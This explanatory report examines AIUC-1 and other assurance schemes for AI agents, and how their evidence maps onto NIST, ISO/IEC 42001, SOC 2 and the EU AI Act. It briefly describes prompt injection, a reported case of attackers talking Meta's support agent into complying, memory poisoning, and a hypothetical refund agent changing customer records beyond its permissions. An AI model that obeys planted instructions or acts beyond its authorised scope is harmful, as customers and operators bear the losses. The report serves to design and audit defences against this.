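# Third-party assurance standards for AI agents and how they map onto risk management frameworks

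## What assurance means and which frameworks agents are measured against

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and make payments. An assurance standard for AI agents sets out what an agent's maker or operator must do, and be able to show, before an outside assessor will vouch for the agent. Typical requirements are independent tests, data policies, limits on what the agent can access, and logs of its actions. One example is AIUC-1, a private standard that an American start-up launched in 2025. General frameworks for managing AI risks are older, and a company that pays for an assessment of its agent usually wants to use the same evidence for those frameworks. It therefore draws up a mapping, or crosswalk, which is a table showing how the items of one framework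 relate to those of another.

Suppose an online retailer wants to buy a customer-support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds without human approval. The retailer's purchasing manager asks the vendor what happens if the agent refunds the wrong customer. The vendor replies with its SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's account of a service company's general controls, which software vendors routinely give to customers who ask about security. The manager may learn from it that the vendor restricts who can log in to its servers and closes the accounts of people who leave, which is useful but barely addresses the question. The agent already has permission to issue refunds, so it might pay the wrong person because it misread an order number or because a caller talked it into paying. The manager needs to know whether each refund is capped, whether the software checks that the order belongs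 to the person asking, whether anyone has tried to trick the agent, and what the vendor does when a refund goes wrong.

The security writer Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks such as unauthorised actions by an agent, or prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. A case from June 2026 may illustrate such a failure. Chipo P, an individual who wrote to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the financial system, described a breach of Meta's customer-support agent in which the attackers talked to the agent and it complied, without their hacking the model or the computers it ran on. If that account is right, an accurate report on the security of Meta's servers could still have given no warning of the breach.

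### Agents and the systems around them

Definitions of "agent" differ in how much they require of a system. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB, in a consultation on the use of AI in finance, reserved "agentic AI" for autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex high-level goals independently. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote AIUC-1, proposed a less demanding definition in its July 2026 reply to the FSB, *Response to Consultation*. Under that definition, an agent pursues a goal that someone else has specified and can select, order and execute actions with "a degree of autonomy", but it does not have to reason well, or at all.

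A lower threshold for what counts as an agent is better for assurance. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates banks, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. A definition based on sophistication would exclude a simple refund bot but include the drafting assistant.

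AIUC also distinguishes the agent from the agentic system, which is the whole arrangement in which one or more agents work. The system includes the model, the prompts that instruct it, the data it can look up, its tools, its permissions, the points where a human must approve something, and the environment in which it all runs. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can request, and each request, such as one to issue a refund, is a tool call.

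The distinction matters because most of what the purchasing manager wants to know is about the system. Suppose two retailers use the same model. One lets it issue refunds of up to $50 and sends anything larger to a person, while the other sets no limit. The model may be equally easy to deceive at both, but the first retailer can lose at most $50 on any refund the model issues. AIUC concludes that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under adequate control. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the retail example supports it independently.

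### Audit, assurance and the words around them

The $50 cap is a control, meaning a measure that serves some requirement, in this case that the agent should take only authorised actions. An assessor can check its design effectiveness, which is whether the cap would do its job if the software applied it. A cap on each refund has a design flaw if the agent can pay the same customer forty times in an hour. An assessor can also check its operating effectiveness, which is whether the cap worked over some period, and this requires records. For example, the assessor needs the refund log to confirm that no larger payment went out in March, because the settings page shows only that the cap exists today.

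Practitioners often use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by drawing on business accounting. It describes an accountant's audit as a check of a company's statements and records against the activities they represent. Assurance includes that check and also examines the processes that produced the records, so the assessor gathers feedback from employees, observes how the organisation behaves and inspects its quality controls.

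Carried over to AI, the distinction has three parts:

- An audit concerns the outcomes of a system, while assurance concerns both the outcomes and the process behind them.
- An audit mostly comes after deployment, while assurance runs through the system's whole life.
- An audit is more punitive, a search for what is wrong and which rules the system breaks, while assurance is meant to help the people responsible to improve it.

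On this view, an audit is a large part of assurance. An auditor of the refund agent would compare the March log with the refund policy and list the payments that violated it. An assurance provider would also find out who chose the cap, whether anyone reads the log, and what changed after the last mistake.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these meanings, and other researchers they cite use "audit" for work that also covers process. The contrast between outcomes and process is the most useful of the three, because a clean log for one month is weak evidence about the next if nobody can say why it was clean. The contrast between punishing and helping is weaker, because the constructive attitude that Kim and colleagues recommend is in tension with the independence they also want. An assessor who helped design a control is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

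A narrower definition avoids this trouble. Assurance is a reasoned conclusion, based on evidence, about whether controls are suitable and working. AIUC's definition of "deployment-specific assurance" is similar, but adds that the conclusion holds within an approved operating envelope, meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and approvals within which the system may run. The OCC also tells examiners to treat assurance as evidence that an agent's controls "continue to operate effectively", and lists testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit as its sources.

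An attestation is a signed statement in which an assessor reports a conclusion about someone else's controls or claims, such as the SOC 2 report that the vendor sent. Certification is a formal statement that something meets specified criteria, as when a certification body declares that a company's way of managing AI conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, which gives others a reason to trust its certificates beyond its own word. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 departs from the usual accreditation pattern because AIUC itself accredits the firms that audit against its standard.

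Certification and assurance are different, and AIUC warned the FSB against treating them as synonyms. A certificate shows that a vendor met a standard's criteria, but someone has to examine a particular business to determine whether the vendor's controls suit it. Suppose a standard requires a limit on transaction size, and the vendor sets one at $10,000. The vendor meets the criterion and can be certified, but for a retailer whose average order is $40, that is close to no limit.

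Assessments are also classified by who does them. When the vendor's own engineers try to trick the refund agent and write up the results, that is a first-party assessment. When the retailer has its security staff examine the agent before signing, the assessment is second-party, because the retailer is a customer with its own stake in the result. A third-party assessment is done by someone other than the system's maker, operator or customer; the standard example is an outside audit firm. Kim and colleagues define third parties more loosely in a footnote, as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include employees of the same company who work on other teams, although elsewhere the paper contrasts third-party assurance with internal assurance.

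Banks speak of three "lines", which can be confused with first, second and third parties. In the arrangement that AIUC described to the FSB, the owner of a deployment assesses it first, a separate function inside the bank then challenges that assessment, and internal audit reviews the whole as "third-line assurance". Because internal audit is part of the bank, its review of an agent that the bank built is a first-party assessment, even if the auditors are independent of the team that wrote the code. AIUC lists outside assessment as a further step for when the bank lacks the skill, independence or access to evidence to do the work itself, or when the agent has a great deal of authority.

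### Four kinds of framework

Buyers and vendors of agents repeatedly encounter the same four documents: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the EU AI Act. These differ in what they govern, who can vouch for compliance, and how much they bear on what an agent does while it is running, though people often list them as if they were competing versions of the same thing.

**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)** is voluntary guidance released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size in any sector and has four core functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's tolerance for risk, and applies across the other three. Map establishes the context in which a system will work and whom it could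 affect. Measure covers testing and evaluating the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them and monitoring them afterwards. A retailer following the framework would record that its agent can move money, test how often it pays the wrong person, decide whether that rate is tolerable, and name someone to be accountable.

This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify what rate the retailer should tolerate or which attacks to try. The framework describes an AI system as generating outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That description can be stretched to cover an agent's tool calls, but NIST plainly did not write it with them in mind. Zeltser describes the AI RMF as guidance with "no direct certification path", so a vendor's claim to follow it is a first-party claim unless the vendor has hired someone to check.

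According to the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0 from 2023 "is being revised", but no new version had appeared by early December 2026. The only changes listed in the notice are those that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to make, which are to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes have no bearing on agents. NIST has also supplemented the framework with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Consultants still work from version 1.0. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), whose publisher last reviewed its framing in October, maps it to the expectations of American financial regulators.

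American agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may confuse readers looking for the framework today. The OCC cites an October 2026 executive order for the usage. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified in September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its work with AI. Accredited certification bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, so it is the obvious choice for a company that wants an AI governance certificate from an established scheme.

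The ISO standard's content is nevertheless close to the Govern function in NIST's AI RMF. Microsoft submitted a crosswalk between the two documents, which NIST lists in *Crosswalk Documents*, where it makes clear that it does not endorse any of the entries. The copy that NIST hosts uses the final draft of the ISO standard. It matches the AI RMF item on setting the level of risk management according to the organisation's risk tolerance with the ISO clauses on AI risk assessment and AI risk treatment. It matches the item on periodic review with clauses on assessment, treatment and the impact of AI systems. Both items call for a process. A vendor could have evidence for each of them by assessing its refund agent, rating the risk as high, choosing a treatment and scheduling a review, even if the agent had paid the wrong person that morning. A good process should make such an error less likely,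 but the certificate attests only to the process.

**SOC 2** comes from accounting and is governed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It results in an attestation, in which an outside auditor examines evidence and reports on a vendor's controls as a service organisation. The AI RMF has no such third-party examination. However, SOC 2 was developed before AI agents needed assurance. A SOC 2 report may well cover the systems an agent runs on, but its ordinary scope doesn't require the auditor to test whether someone could persuade the agent to issue an improper refund.

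**The EU AI Act** is a law, Regulation 2024/1689. Braidwood's *NIST AI RMF vs EU AI Act* puts the maximum penalty at €35 million or 7% of global turnover, which sets the Act apart from the other three. The Act places duties on those who provide AI systems and those who use them professionally, and the duties grow with the risk of the use. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the required assessment itself, but for some, an officially designated body must do it. In either case, regulators and courts ultimately decide whether the system complies.

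Of the four, the Act comes closest to covering run-time behaviour, since it requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight. But those duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The purchasing manager's original case, a shop's refund agent, is not clearly on the list, so the most relevant provisions may not apply to it.

### Where agent standards fit

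ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 both lead to a judgement about an organisation, whereas an agent standard leads to one about an identified system, which is much closer to what the manager asked. AIUC says that AIUC-1 applies to identified agentic systems and combines evidence about controls with technical testing. For the refund agent, an assessor would look for the setting that restricts which tools it can use, the transaction limit and the record of its tool calls. The assessor would also want the results of a test in which somebody tried to make the agent pay out without authority.

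*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as layers, with the ISO standard applying to the enterprise and AIUC-1 to the particular use. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1, and Schellman gains if clients decide they need both certificates. Still, Zeltser, who is far more sceptical of AIUC-1, makes the same distinction and advises buyers to check for both.

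The two standards are less separate than the layered picture suggests, and Sigman himself writes of "significant overlap" between them. The overlap probably arises because AIUC-1 includes many organisational requirements, such as named owners, approval procedures, plans for failures and checks on suppliers. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have much of that paperwork, but the certificate doesn't show that the company has tested its agent.

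Evidence gathered for the agent standard therefore tends to be useful for the general frameworks, but the reverse is harder. A report on attempts to extract unauthorised refunds is the kind of evidence needed for NIST's Measure function, and it can show that a risk treatment under ISO/IEC 42001 was implemented as well as recorded. A policy of testing high-risk agents every quarter is good evidence of governance, but it doesn't show how the agent performed in the test.

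The results can also go in the retailer's own file on the vendor, but AIUC itself urges caution about relying on them there. Its reply to the FSB proposes that a provider's certificate may inform a buyer's checks, but does not by itself show that the buyer has configured and controlled the agent properly in its own environment. For example, if the vendor's assessor tested the agent with a $50 cap and the retailer switches the cap off, the retailer is running a system that nobody has assessed.

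## How an agent standard turns a risk into something an auditor can check

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in July 2025. The company's founders came from the AI developer Anthropic, according to a company profile in an announcement by the accounting firm KPMG. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance, which writes security standards for cloud computing, and MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The standard is also backed by a consortium of security executives, which had more than 60 members when AIUC accredited Schellman and has more than 250 according to KPMG's announcement. Those figures suggest that people who approve software purchases at large companies are interested in the standard, but they don't show how much any of them contributed to the text.

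The standard's text is easier to judge, because AIUC attached the full 15 July 2026 release to its reply to the FSB. The standard groups its requirements, which are outcomes a vendor must achieve, into six domains.

| Domain | Requirements in force, July 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| B. Security | 10 | Prevent unauthorised agent actions |
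| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent out-of-scope outputs, such as healthcare advice from a shop's agent |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for harmful outputs, with a named owner |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse of the agent for cyber attacks |

Accountability is a larger domain than Safety, which the software vendor Aguardic and the newsletter Resilient Cyber both describe as the largest. Twelve of Accountability's fifteen requirements begin with the word "document" or "establish", so a vendor can do much of what they require by writing things down and following what it wrote. Most of the requirements about what an agent does are in Security, Safety and Reliability.

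### Following one requirement down to the evidence

Suppose a caller tells the retailer's refund agent that she has moved and asks it to correct her address. The vendor built the agent to look up orders and issue refunds, but its engineers gave it a login that can also edit customer records because that was the quickest way to get it working. The agent changes the address, although nobody authorised it to make such changes. If the caller is an impostor, she will receive the customer's next parcel.

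Requirement B006, "Prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", addresses this risk. The vendor must implement safeguards that stop agents from "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges". Resilient Cyber explains the concern that an agent could overstep through a chain of reasoning or a made-up tool call. The requirement is too broad for an auditor to check directly, so AIUC-1 places more specific controls under it.

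The first control, which AIUC numbers B006.1, is a technical restriction on what the agent can reach. For example, a vendor can limit the agent to approved services or have each service check whether the agent may use it. The second, B006.2, is monitoring, with an alert when the agent tries to go beyond its limits. The text also lists optional safeguards. A vendor may have the agent run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't touch anything else. It may check each tool call against a written policy before the call goes through. It may also watch for unapproved changes to the descriptions of tools offered over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside software. Such a change could make a harmless tool dangerous after someone has approved it.

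The last step is to gather evidence. To check the design of B006.1, an auditor of the refund agent could inspect the configuration that lists which services the agent's login can reach. If editing customer records is on the list, the control has failed, regardless of the vendor's policy. To check the operation of B006.2, the auditor could ask for the log of blocked requests and find out who received each alert. An empty log could mean that the agent never attempted anything that should be blocked or that the alerts don't work, so a careful auditor would have somebody trigger one deliberately.

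B006 does much less about the purchasing manager's original worry, a refund to the wrong customer. The agent is allowed to issue refunds, so a mistaken one goes through an approved service and may not trigger an alert. AIUC's illustration for the FSB, which concerns an unauthorised refund, cites D003 and D004 rather than B006. For D003, which covers unsafe tool calls, it lists four items of evidence: the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls, the limits on rates or transactions, the records of tool calls, and human approval for sensitive actions if the vendor has chosen to add it. Under D004, an outside tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A buyer concerned about one risk may therefore need to read the evidence for several requirements.

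The chain also leaves much to the auditor's judgement, so two honest auditors could pass very different arrangements. Most controls name a type of measure and give examples, but they rarely give numbers. D003 calls for transaction caps without giving an amount, and B006 doesn't specify how quickly anyone must respond to an alert. This is hard to avoid in a standard that has to fit both a refund bot and an agent that writes software.

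Some requirements are much easier to satisfy with documentation than B006 is. The only control for E005 is a document describing how the vendor secures stored data. F001 and F002 cover misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main control for each is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the vendor can meet it with another company's document. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society domains, and advises buyers to ask what testing was behind them. The July text supports this warning for Society but only partly for Safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for outside testers at least every three months.

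### What an applicant must do and what it may add

The text of AIUC-1 sorts controls into "shoulds", which appear to be mandatory, and "mays", which appear to be supplemental. This can mislead readers used to ISO standards, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. AIUC keeps the official designations in an online registry, but its reply to the FSB fits this reading. For example, AIUC calls human approval for sensitive tool calls a supplemental control in that reply, and the text lists it as a "may".

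Whole requirements can be optional too. AIUC's reply identifies five:

- C007, flagging high-risk outputs for human review
- C008, monitoring the agent across categories of risk
- C009, letting users give feedback and intervene while the agent is working
- E013, a quality management system
- E017, a policy on transparency, with documents describing the system

There are probably optional requirements beyond these five, because none of the five is in the Security domain, which Aguardic's March 2026 guide describes as a mix of mandatory and optional requirements. A "should" under an optional requirement applies only to a vendor that has selected that requirement.

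Much of the human oversight is optional, so a buyer can't assume from the certificate that a person is monitoring the agent. A vendor could apparently have its refund agent certified without flagging risky outputs for human review, giving customers a button to stop the agent, or requiring human approval of large refunds. The plans for security breaches and harmful outputs mention the ability to freeze the system, but only as an example of what a plan might contain. There are good reasons to leave these measures optional, since an agent that needs a person's approval for every action is of little use, and a low refund cap may protect the retailer better than an inattentive reviewer.

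AIUC also decides which requirements apply based on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and the setting in which it runs. Sometimes the answer is obvious from a requirement's wording. B010, on secure patterns in generated code, applies to a coding agent but not to a refund agent that writes no code. The control on telling callers that they are speaking to an AI applies only if the agent talks. D003 applies to nearly any agent that can act on other systems, and a refund agent is a very good example.

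### The counts and the revisions

Descriptions of AIUC-1 differ on whether it has 49, 51 or 53 requirements, and each figure is right for some release or way of counting. The standard had 51 numbered requirements at the start of 2026. The January revision merged E007, on recording approvals of system changes, into E004, and E014, on transparency reports, into E017. That left 49, the number LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists for the January version, although LatticeFlow calls them controls. The July text has two requirements that Aguardic's March count lacks, A008, on leaked passwords and other secrets, and B010, on generated code. The numbering now runs to 53, but two of those entries are retired, so 51 are in force.

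The figure 51 can therefore refer to two different lists. Adversis' unofficial guide, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, uses it for the older list, which includes the two retired requirements and lacks the two new ones. Anyone comparing a vendor's evidence with a 51-item checklist can tell which list it is by looking for A008 and B010.

A figure of 130 controls, half of them mandatory, also circulates, but it doesn't match a direct count of the July text. The requirements in force contain 118 "should" items and 66 "may" items, so nearly two-thirds of the 184 are "shoulds". AIUC's registry probably combines items. For instance, D004 has three "shoulds" in the text (appoint qualified testers, test every quarter, keep records), but AIUC cites a single control, D004.1. If the registry folds the 118 "shoulds" into about 65 controls and leaves most of the "mays" separate, the total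 is about 130, with about half mandatory. This makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, the January 2026 revision merged requirements, sorted evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party categories, and introduced a questionnaire that scopes the assessment by what the agent can do. The wiki gives the theme of the second-quarter revision, due in April, as "Strengthening MCP security, agent permissions & third-party risk". Several passages in the July text fit that theme and probably date from that revision, including the references to MCP in B006 and D003, A003's option of separate permissions for each agent, and E009's alerts about unusual third-party access. The two new requirements, on secrets and on generated code, fit the theme less well and most likely arrived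 in July.

On the same schedule, another revision was due in October 2026, so a buyer who receives a certificate from late 2026 should ask which release the auditor used and look up the differences in the change history that AIUC publishes. One such certificate is held by the accounting-software company BlackLine. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the company announced it in November and described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one.

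Frequent revision is useful because new attacks on agents appear every few months, but it means that two certificates from the same year can cover different requirements. The July release includes a requirement for secure generated code that assessors did not have in March, so a coding agent examined in March was not held to it, while a rival product examined against the July release was.

### From application to certificate

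A vendor that wants a certificate goes through five steps:

1. **Gap analysis.** Someone compares the vendor's existing controls with the requirements that apply to its agent. For the refund agent, this is when the login that can edit customer records ought to come to light.
2. **Remediation.** The vendor closes the gaps, for example by narrowing the login and adding an alert.
3. **Technical testing.** AIUC runs the technical evaluations itself. The audit firm Sensiba says that they involve thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make the agent misbehave.
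4. **Audit.** An outside firm that AIUC has accredited assesses the applicable controls. Sensiba says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which is more than a reading of policies.
5. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate.

Sensiba says the audit comes before the testing, so the order may vary, but both must be complete before AIUC issues a certificate. AIUC then repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit recurs every year. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

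The auditor examines the controls and writes a report, while AIUC carries out the attacks on the agent and makes the final decision. Auditors also sell help with the earlier steps. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, for example, offers to help organisations "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents.

The supply of auditors is growing. Sensiba, which began with provisional accreditation, announced on 4 November 2026 that it was fully accredited as an assessor. The British certification body BSI markets a certification that its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. This appears to be the same scheme under a different name, so a buyer shouldn't count it as a second standard.

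### How other schemes divide the work

The Cloud Security Alliance has a set of controls for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, and an assurance programme that draws on it, called STAR for AI. The matrix is organised by role, with separate guidelines for companies that provide AI applications, companies that run platforms connecting models and workflows, and customers who use AI.

Its first control, A&A-01, requires an organisation to have audit and assurance policies and to review them at least once a year or after significant changes. For a company that provides an application, such as the vendor of the refund agent, Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells the auditor to verify that these policies cover each cloud environment in use and that audit procedures are part of how the company builds and releases its software. For a customer, such as the retailer,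 Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells the auditor to confirm that procurement policies state which audits vendors must undergo.

The matrix has the advantage of including guidelines for the customer, because a standard that examines the vendor's agent is poorly suited to catching a retailer that switches off the refund cap. However, A&A-01 is a control on policies, so a vendor could satisfy it without anyone sending the agent a hostile message. B006 at least directs the auditor to the agent's own permissions.

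The two schemes have also begun to appear together in the Alliance's STAR Registry, a public list of the security and privacy controls that cloud and AI providers have in place. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that a company already on the registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to its entry once it held the certificate. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, the entry for a maker of AI software for coaching sales staff, explains that AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product". The mark reports the outcome of AIUC's process and doesn't mean that the Alliance has also tested the agent. The Alliance is also not independent of AIUC-1, because it contributed to the standard.

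An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, and does not certify an agent named on it. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for a fictional company whose product is called the "Debra AI Agent solution". Under that statement, the certificate covers the management system governing the company's role as a provider, and Debra is mentioned to identify what the company provides. A hurried buyer would see the agent's name and conclude that an assessor had certified Debra. The auditor may test some systems, but Sensiba lists this with interviews and document reviews as a way of gathering evidence about the management system.

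| Scheme | Unit assessed | How the assessor tests | Renewal | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An identified agentic system | Adversarial tests of the agent and an audit of controls | Quarterly tests, annual audit | Public, with a change history |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | An organisation in a particular role | Checks on controls, following guidelines for each role | Policies reviewed at least yearly; listed certificates keep their own cycles | Published by the Alliance |
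| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Interviews, document reviews and system testing | Three years, with surveillance audits in between | Sold by ISO |

Each scheme's renewal period suits what it assesses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, and *Maintaining Compliance*, from the training site startiso.pages.dev, puts the surveillance audits at roughly one and two years after certification. A company's process for approving and reviewing its AI systems may well stay much the same for that long, but an agent probably won't, because its vendor can replace the model or add a tool in an afternoon. AIUC would revise its standard twelve times in those three years if it kept to its schedule.

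Openness is harder to rank. Anyone can read AIUC-1 and criticize it, for example for setting no amount for a transaction cap. ISO charges for its standard, so fewer people examine it casually, although national standards bodies had a say in drafting it. AIUC also publishes a list of the evidence it expects, and the Alliance publishes its instructions to auditors. Both documents help a buyer work out what an assessor probably looked at, which a list of requirements alone would not.

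SOC 2 is also moving closer to agent standards. In October 2026 the AICPA, which governs SOC 2, and AIUC announced a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The AICPA is separately revising the criteria behind SOC 2, and the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

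The joint certification makes sense for the retailer, whose purchasing manager asked about refunds and received a SOC 2 report. A vendor that held it could answer her questions about both its servers and its agent. She would still have to check that both parts cover the same product, because a SOC 2 report can describe a vendor's whole service while the AIUC-1 part covers one agent within it.

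## Which system a certificate covers, and for how long

An AIUC-1 certificate from the vendor is useful to the purchasing manager only if the assessor examined the agent she is buying, set up roughly as she will run it, and nothing important has changed since.

The scope of an assessment is the system the assessor examined, including its boundary. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the system may run. AIUC's full definition for the FSB includes the system's tasks, tools, limits, users and environment, and the rules for monitoring and escalation. For the refund agent, the payment tool is part of the scope, while the envelope might allow refunds of up to $50 on orders from the past 30 days. If the agent refunds $45 on a two-year-old order, it is still the system the assessor examined, but it is running outside its envelope.

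AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the importance or risk of the use, the effectiveness of a control, the envelope, or an earlier assurance conclusion. A vendor that replaces the agent's model therefore can't call the change immaterial just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What a scope statement has to name

AIUC gave the FSB a list of what an assessed system's boundary may include, depending on the use. The table below applies the main items to the refund agent, with invented entries.

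| Item | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider, model name and exact version, with automatic upgrades switched off |
| Prompts | The instructions and filters in force on the day of the test |
| Data sources | The order database and the retailer's refund policy |
| Memory | Notes on the current conversation, deleted when it ends |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment, email to the customer |
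| Permissions | Can read orders and pay refunds of up to $50; cannot edit customer records |
| Sub-agents | One, which translates messages and cannot reach the payment tool |
| Human approvals | A supervisor approves anything above $50 |
| Environment | The live chat on the retailer's website, but not the telephone line |

A mistake in any of these entries, even those that look like minor technical details, could make the assessment irrelevant. For example, if the agent keeps its notes after a conversation ends, an attacker might plant an instruction in one chat that affects the next customer's refund.

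In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser tells buyers to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. That may be too pessimistic, since a thorough audit can have a carelessly written scope, but the buyer has no way to tell.

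### Why assessing the model or the provider falls short

A vendor might reply that a leading developer built and tested the model, and that the vendor itself holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. AIUC argues that neither fact shows that a particular deployment is well controlled. Its argument can be set out as follows:

1. Whether a deployment is well controlled depends on its configuration, including its tools, permissions and limits.
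2. Deployments that share a model and a provider can have different configurations.
3. An assessment of the model, or of the provider's governance, does not examine the configuration of a given deployment.
4. Therefore, such an assessment cannot establish that the deployment is well controlled.

The first premise is clearly true of an agent's actions. Even a model that is hard to deceive will sometimes make mistakes, and the refund cap limits how much each one can cost. The premise is weaker for what the agent tells customers, because whether it invents a refund policy depends heavily on the model. AIUC-1 itself relies on evidence about the model for some risks. For example, it accepts the developer's test results for misuse in cyber attacks.

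The second premise is true if each retailer sets its own cap, but a vendor could also sell a locked agent with the same prompts, tools and cap for every retailer. An assessment of that agent would cover most of each deployment. Each retailer would still have its own orders and refund policy, so someone should check that the agent reads them correctly.

The third premise is the weakest, because governance auditors sometimes look at individual systems. If an auditor confirmed that the vendor tests every new customer's configuration before launch, and saw the test record for this retailer, that would be indirect evidence about the deployment. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, so a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which configurations the auditor looked at, if any.

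The conclusion is therefore right if it means that evidence about the model or the provider is not enough by itself, but such evidence still has some value. The same is true of an AIUC-1 certificate after a retailer changes the settings that the assessor tested.

Checking every deployment from scratch would be expensive. AIUC proposes that the industry develop consistent disclosures, change notices and pooled assurance for providers, while each financial institution checks its own configuration. This seems sensible for retailers too, since a hundred shops don't each need to repeat the same test of the same model.

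### The vendor's choice of system

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Vendors can therefore decide which of their products qualify and which one to submit. They have the same discretion over the agent's tools, data flows and deployment context. A vendor could submit an agent that only answers questions and leave out the one that pays refunds, or submit the refund agent with its payment tool disconnected.

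AIUC's July 2026 reply partly answers him. AIUC proposes a definition of an agent broad enough to include a simple refund bot and states that AIUC-1 applies to identified agentic systems. The list of boundary items shows what identifying one properly would involve. However, the definition and the list are advice to the FSB about how banks should assess agents, not requirements of AIUC-1. AIUC's scoping method determines which requirements apply to a system, so someone has to choose the system first.

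The main problem is that vendors choose what to submit. A better definition would make the vendor admit that its refund bot is an agent, but the vendor could still decide not to submit it. This is common in voluntary certification, and Zeltser carries the question of scope over from SOC 2. In AIUC-1, though, a narrow scope also reduces the number of requirements. A vendor that excludes an agent's code-writing feature avoids both an assessment of that feature and the requirement for secure generated code. A precise scope statement lets the buyer see what the vendor included. AIUC could also require vendors to list the agents and tools they left out.

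A vendor with ten agents may have only one certificate. Sigman writes that organisations with several agents typically certify the riskiest first, meaning those with the most autonomous decision-making, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. If the vendor did this, the refund agent was probably among the first certified. But Sigman is describing common practice rather than a rule, and a vendor in a hurry has a reason to start with whichever agent is easiest to certify.

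An auditor's findings about one agent's acceptable-use policy, supplier checks and failure plans are relevant to the other nine if all ten share them. Attacks on one agent reveal much less about another with different tools. The agents may also pass work to each other. If the certified refund agent relies on an uncertified agent to confirm a customer's identity, a mistake by the uncertified agent can cause the refund agent to pay the wrong person. The assessor should then include both agents in the assessment, or check that the refund agent verifies what it receives.

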